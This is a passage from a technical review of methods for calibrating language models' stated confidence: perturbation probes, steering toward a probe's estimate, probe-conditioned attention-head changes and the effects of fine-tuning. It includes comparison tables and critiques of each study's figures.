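(z_a − z_b) / |w_a − w_b|

This is the chosen token's lead divided by a fixed distance. CCPS therefore tests the stability of only the last step of the calculation, and a firmly held misconception could look as stable as a known fact. The perturbations may still help by putting the information in a form that a small classifier can use.

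The table compares CCPS with Kapoor's method of training a LoRA adapter to judge answers. The figures are averages over the subjects in MMLU.

| | Multiple choice: ECE, LoRA | Multiple choice: ECE, CCPS | Multiple choice: AUROC, LoRA | Multiple choice: AUROC, CCPS | Open-ended: ECE, LoRA | Open-ended: ECE, CCPS | Open-ended: AUROC, LoRA | Open-ended: AUROC, CCPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
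| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.065 | 0.628 | 0.771 | 0.088 | 0.080 | 0.709 | 0.693 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.121 | 0.063 | 0.648 | 0.816 | 0.094 | 0.067 | 0.693 | 0.666 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.082 | 0.058 | 0.565 | 0.833 | 0.108 | 0.068 | 0.682 | 0.714 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.452 | 0.063 | 0.516 | 0.828 | 0.229 | 0.087 | 0.563 | 0.664 |

CCPS had lower ECE throughout and separated correct from incorrect answers much better on multiple-choice questions. On open-ended questions, the adapter had higher AUROC in the two smaller models.

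Some of the competing methods may have been badly trained. The adapter for Qwen2.5 32B did no better on multiple-choice questions than asking the original model for P(True). Ordinary probes on the hidden states had AUROCs of about 0.50 in every model, whereas other researchers regularly get 0.7 to 0.9 from such probes. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also searched for the best architecture for CCPS but took the adapter's main settings from earlier work.

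CCPS has only 9,542 trainable weights for multiple-choice questions, compared with 4.2 to 10.5 million for the adapters, so training it takes little compute. But the number of trained weights doesn't determine how much compute it takes to run. The output matrix of Llama 3.1 8B has 525 million weights, so applying it five more times takes about a third as much arithmetic as generating the token did. An adapter that judges the answer needs its own pass through the network.

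### Steering towards a probe's estimate

CCPS produces a score outside the model's text. Miao and Ungar instead used a probe to choose a number and a steering vector to make the model write it.

In the first stage, an accuracy probe predicts how often the model will answer a question correctly. Isotonic regression, fitted on validation questions, corrects this prediction, and the corrected value becomes the target confidence.

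The second stage finds the steering strength that should produce the target. On validation questions, Miao and Ungar tried 41 strengths α from −2 to +2 and recorded the average stated confidence f(α) at each. For a new question with target t, they read the curve backwards:

α = f⁻¹(t)

In one steering test, Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence averaged 45.3% without steering and 37.4% at a steering strength of α = −0.25. If the probe's target were 41%, α should be about −0.14. The method then adds the confidence vector, scaled by α, to the hidden states while the model writes its confidence.

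When Miao and Ungar steered a model that was solving problems and rating its confidence in the same reply, stronger steering lowered its accuracy on the problems. The method therefore leaves the model unsteered while it solves the problem and steers it only in a separate pass, where it just rates its confidence. This protects the answers but requires a second generation.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. Miao and Ungar describe this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, but these figures give factors of 4.0, 10.6 and 3.4.

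Each steered confidence was the average of 50 replies, so a single reply would be noisier. Miao and Ungar scored this average against the share of 50 solutions that were right, whereas most of the studies above score each answer as right or wrong. They don't report AUROC for the steered confidences. Their comparison didn't include the same stated confidences after isotonic regression, or the probe's corrected estimate on its own. The second omission matters more because steering adds no information about correctness to that estimate, so a program could print the estimate directly and save the extra pass.

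Steering makes the model's stated confidence depend on an internal signal, but an outside program has to carry that information from the probe to the output because the model doesn't do so on its own.

### Changing attention heads only when a probe objects

Self-attention in each layer is split into parallel units called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, adjust the output of some heads when a probe suggests that a confident answer is wrong. They tested this probe-conditioned head intervention on mathematics problems with two 4-billion-parameter instruction-tuned models. The models wrote their reasoning, an answer, and "yes" or "no" to indicate whether they were confident. Before the intervention, Qwen3-4B wrote "yes" 97.5% of the time.

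The model first writes its reasoning and answer without interference. It then processes a fixed label that introduces the confidence field. At this label, a probe in layer 18 of Qwen estimates the probability p that a "yes" would accompany a wrong answer. If p is below 0.5, nothing changes. Otherwise the output z of each head in layers 19 to 22 becomes

z′ = (1 + (g − 1)p) · z

where g is a number learned for that head. A head with g = 0.2 keeps 28% of its output when p = 0.9. Training adjusts only these 128 numbers. It pushes wrong "yes" answers towards "no", penalizes large drops in confidence for right ones, and keeps g near 1 where a change isn't needed.

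Applied at the last token of the label, the intervention lowered Qwen's ECE from 0.219 to 0.117 and raised its AUROC from 0.665 to 0.903. Among answers marked "yes", it changed the label to "no" for 82.2% of the wrong ones, but also for 10.8% of the right ones. Judging by its initial ECE, Qwen solved roughly three quarters of the problems, so the intervention changed the labels of about two wrong answers for each right one. Applying it to the five preceding tokens instead was more selective. This changed the labels of 63.3% of the wrong answers and 5.1% of the right ones, and gave an ECE of 0.092.

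The intervention had less effect on Gemma3-4B. At the last token, it lowered the model's ECE from 0.263 to 0.169 and raised its AUROC from 0.768 to 0.817. At the five earlier tokens, it changed only 9.5% of the model's wrong "yes" answers. The probe also separated right from wrong answers less well in Gemma, so the intervention had a weaker signal to use.

Experiments at single tokens fit the earlier evidence that confidence reaches the output by several routes. In Qwen, changing the attention heads at the first token of the label corrected 0.1% of the wrong "yes" answers. The same change corrected 70.2% when the later layers could attend only to the problem, not to the reasoning or answer. Restricting attention in this way without changing the heads corrected 1.0%. Later tokens can apparently collect the original information again and override an early change.

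Li and colleagues also tried a fixed steering vector, which had almost no effect. Miao and Ungar's method steers at later layers and sets the strength for each question, so this isn't a fair test of it. The vector was also built from wrong answers marked "no", and Qwen produced few of those. A more informative baseline would replace "yes" with "no" whenever the probe's estimate reached 0.5. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from changing the heads and how much from the probe.

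### What fine-tuning can cost

Reading or steering the signal can leave the model's answers unchanged. Fine-tuning often changes them, sometimes for the better, as in Guo's reinforcement learning, but training Gemma to state its confidence lowered its trivia accuracy by about 8 percentage points. An adapter that switches on only after the model has answered avoids this problem.

Fine-tuning can also change how well other confidence measures that developers rely on work. In *Confident in a Confidence Score*, Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and Cheung (2026) studied ordinary fine-tuning on translation, question answering and mathematics. They tested twelve measures based on token probabilities or agreement between outputs, but not stated confidence, across six models and the three tasks, for 216 comparisons. They scored how well each measure ranks outputs by quality, with 1 for a perfect ranking and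 0 for a random one. They call this calibration, but it is discrimination. After fine-tuning, the score fell in 112 comparisons, 43 of them statistically significant, and rose in 104, 47 of them significant.

The even split may be partly an artefact of how the measures were scored. In all 18 combinations of model and task, the scores for average token probability and average token entropy changed by similar amounts in opposite directions. This would happen if high entropy, which indicates uncertainty, had been counted as high confidence, so that the same improvement appeared as a gain in one measure and a loss in the other. Token probability, which doesn't have this problem, ranked outputs better after fine-tuning in 13 of the 18 combinations, and four of the five declines were in mathematics.

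Fine-tuning can shift the level of confidence even when the ranking improves. *Confident in a Confidence Score* reports that token probabilities tended to rise during training whether or not the outputs got better, and partly reflected how closely a question resembled the training data. A rule that sends every answer below 80% probability to a person may therefore let more errors through after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar shift in Mistral when they trained its stated confidence. Developers should recheck such thresholds after any fine-tuning, but the results don't show that the measures generally stop working.

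### Choosing a method

| | Access needed | Calibration | Discrimination | Model's answers | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Stated numbers | Better, but can't cross 50% | Unchanged | Unchanged | Almost none |
| Probe or CCPS | Hidden states | Often good after fitting | Often better than stated confidence | Unchanged | Very little for a probe, more for CCPS |
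| Two-stage steering | Control of hidden states | Much better on MATH | Not reported | Unchanged with a separate pass | A second generation |
| Head intervention | Control of hidden states | Better in two small models | Better, mainly in Qwen | Unchanged | Little |
| Fine-tuning | Weights or a fine-tuning service | Often very good on familiar questions | Usually better, with exceptions | May improve or get worse | Little or none if the model writes the number itself |

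For a closed model, rescaling is the natural first step, preferably with an offset or isotonic regression. Fine-tuning may also be possible without access to the weights, as it was for GPT-4.1-mini, but reading or steering hidden states is not. With an open model, a probe is usually enough if a program will use the confidence to pass doubtful answers to a person. The program can also show users the probe's number.

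Fine-tuning is worth doing when the model itself has to state its confidence in a single reply, or when training brings out information that a probe misses. Steering and head interventions are harder to justify in a product, because both already depend on a probe, and the product could use the probe's estimate directly. They are more useful for finding out which internal changes alter the reported confidence.

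None of these studies compares all the methods on the same model and questions with the same number of graded answers. Guo's table has no measure of discrimination, Miao and Ungar average 50 steered replies, and Li and colleagues reduce the written confidence to "yes" or "no". The ECE values from the three studies therefore can't be used to rank the methods.
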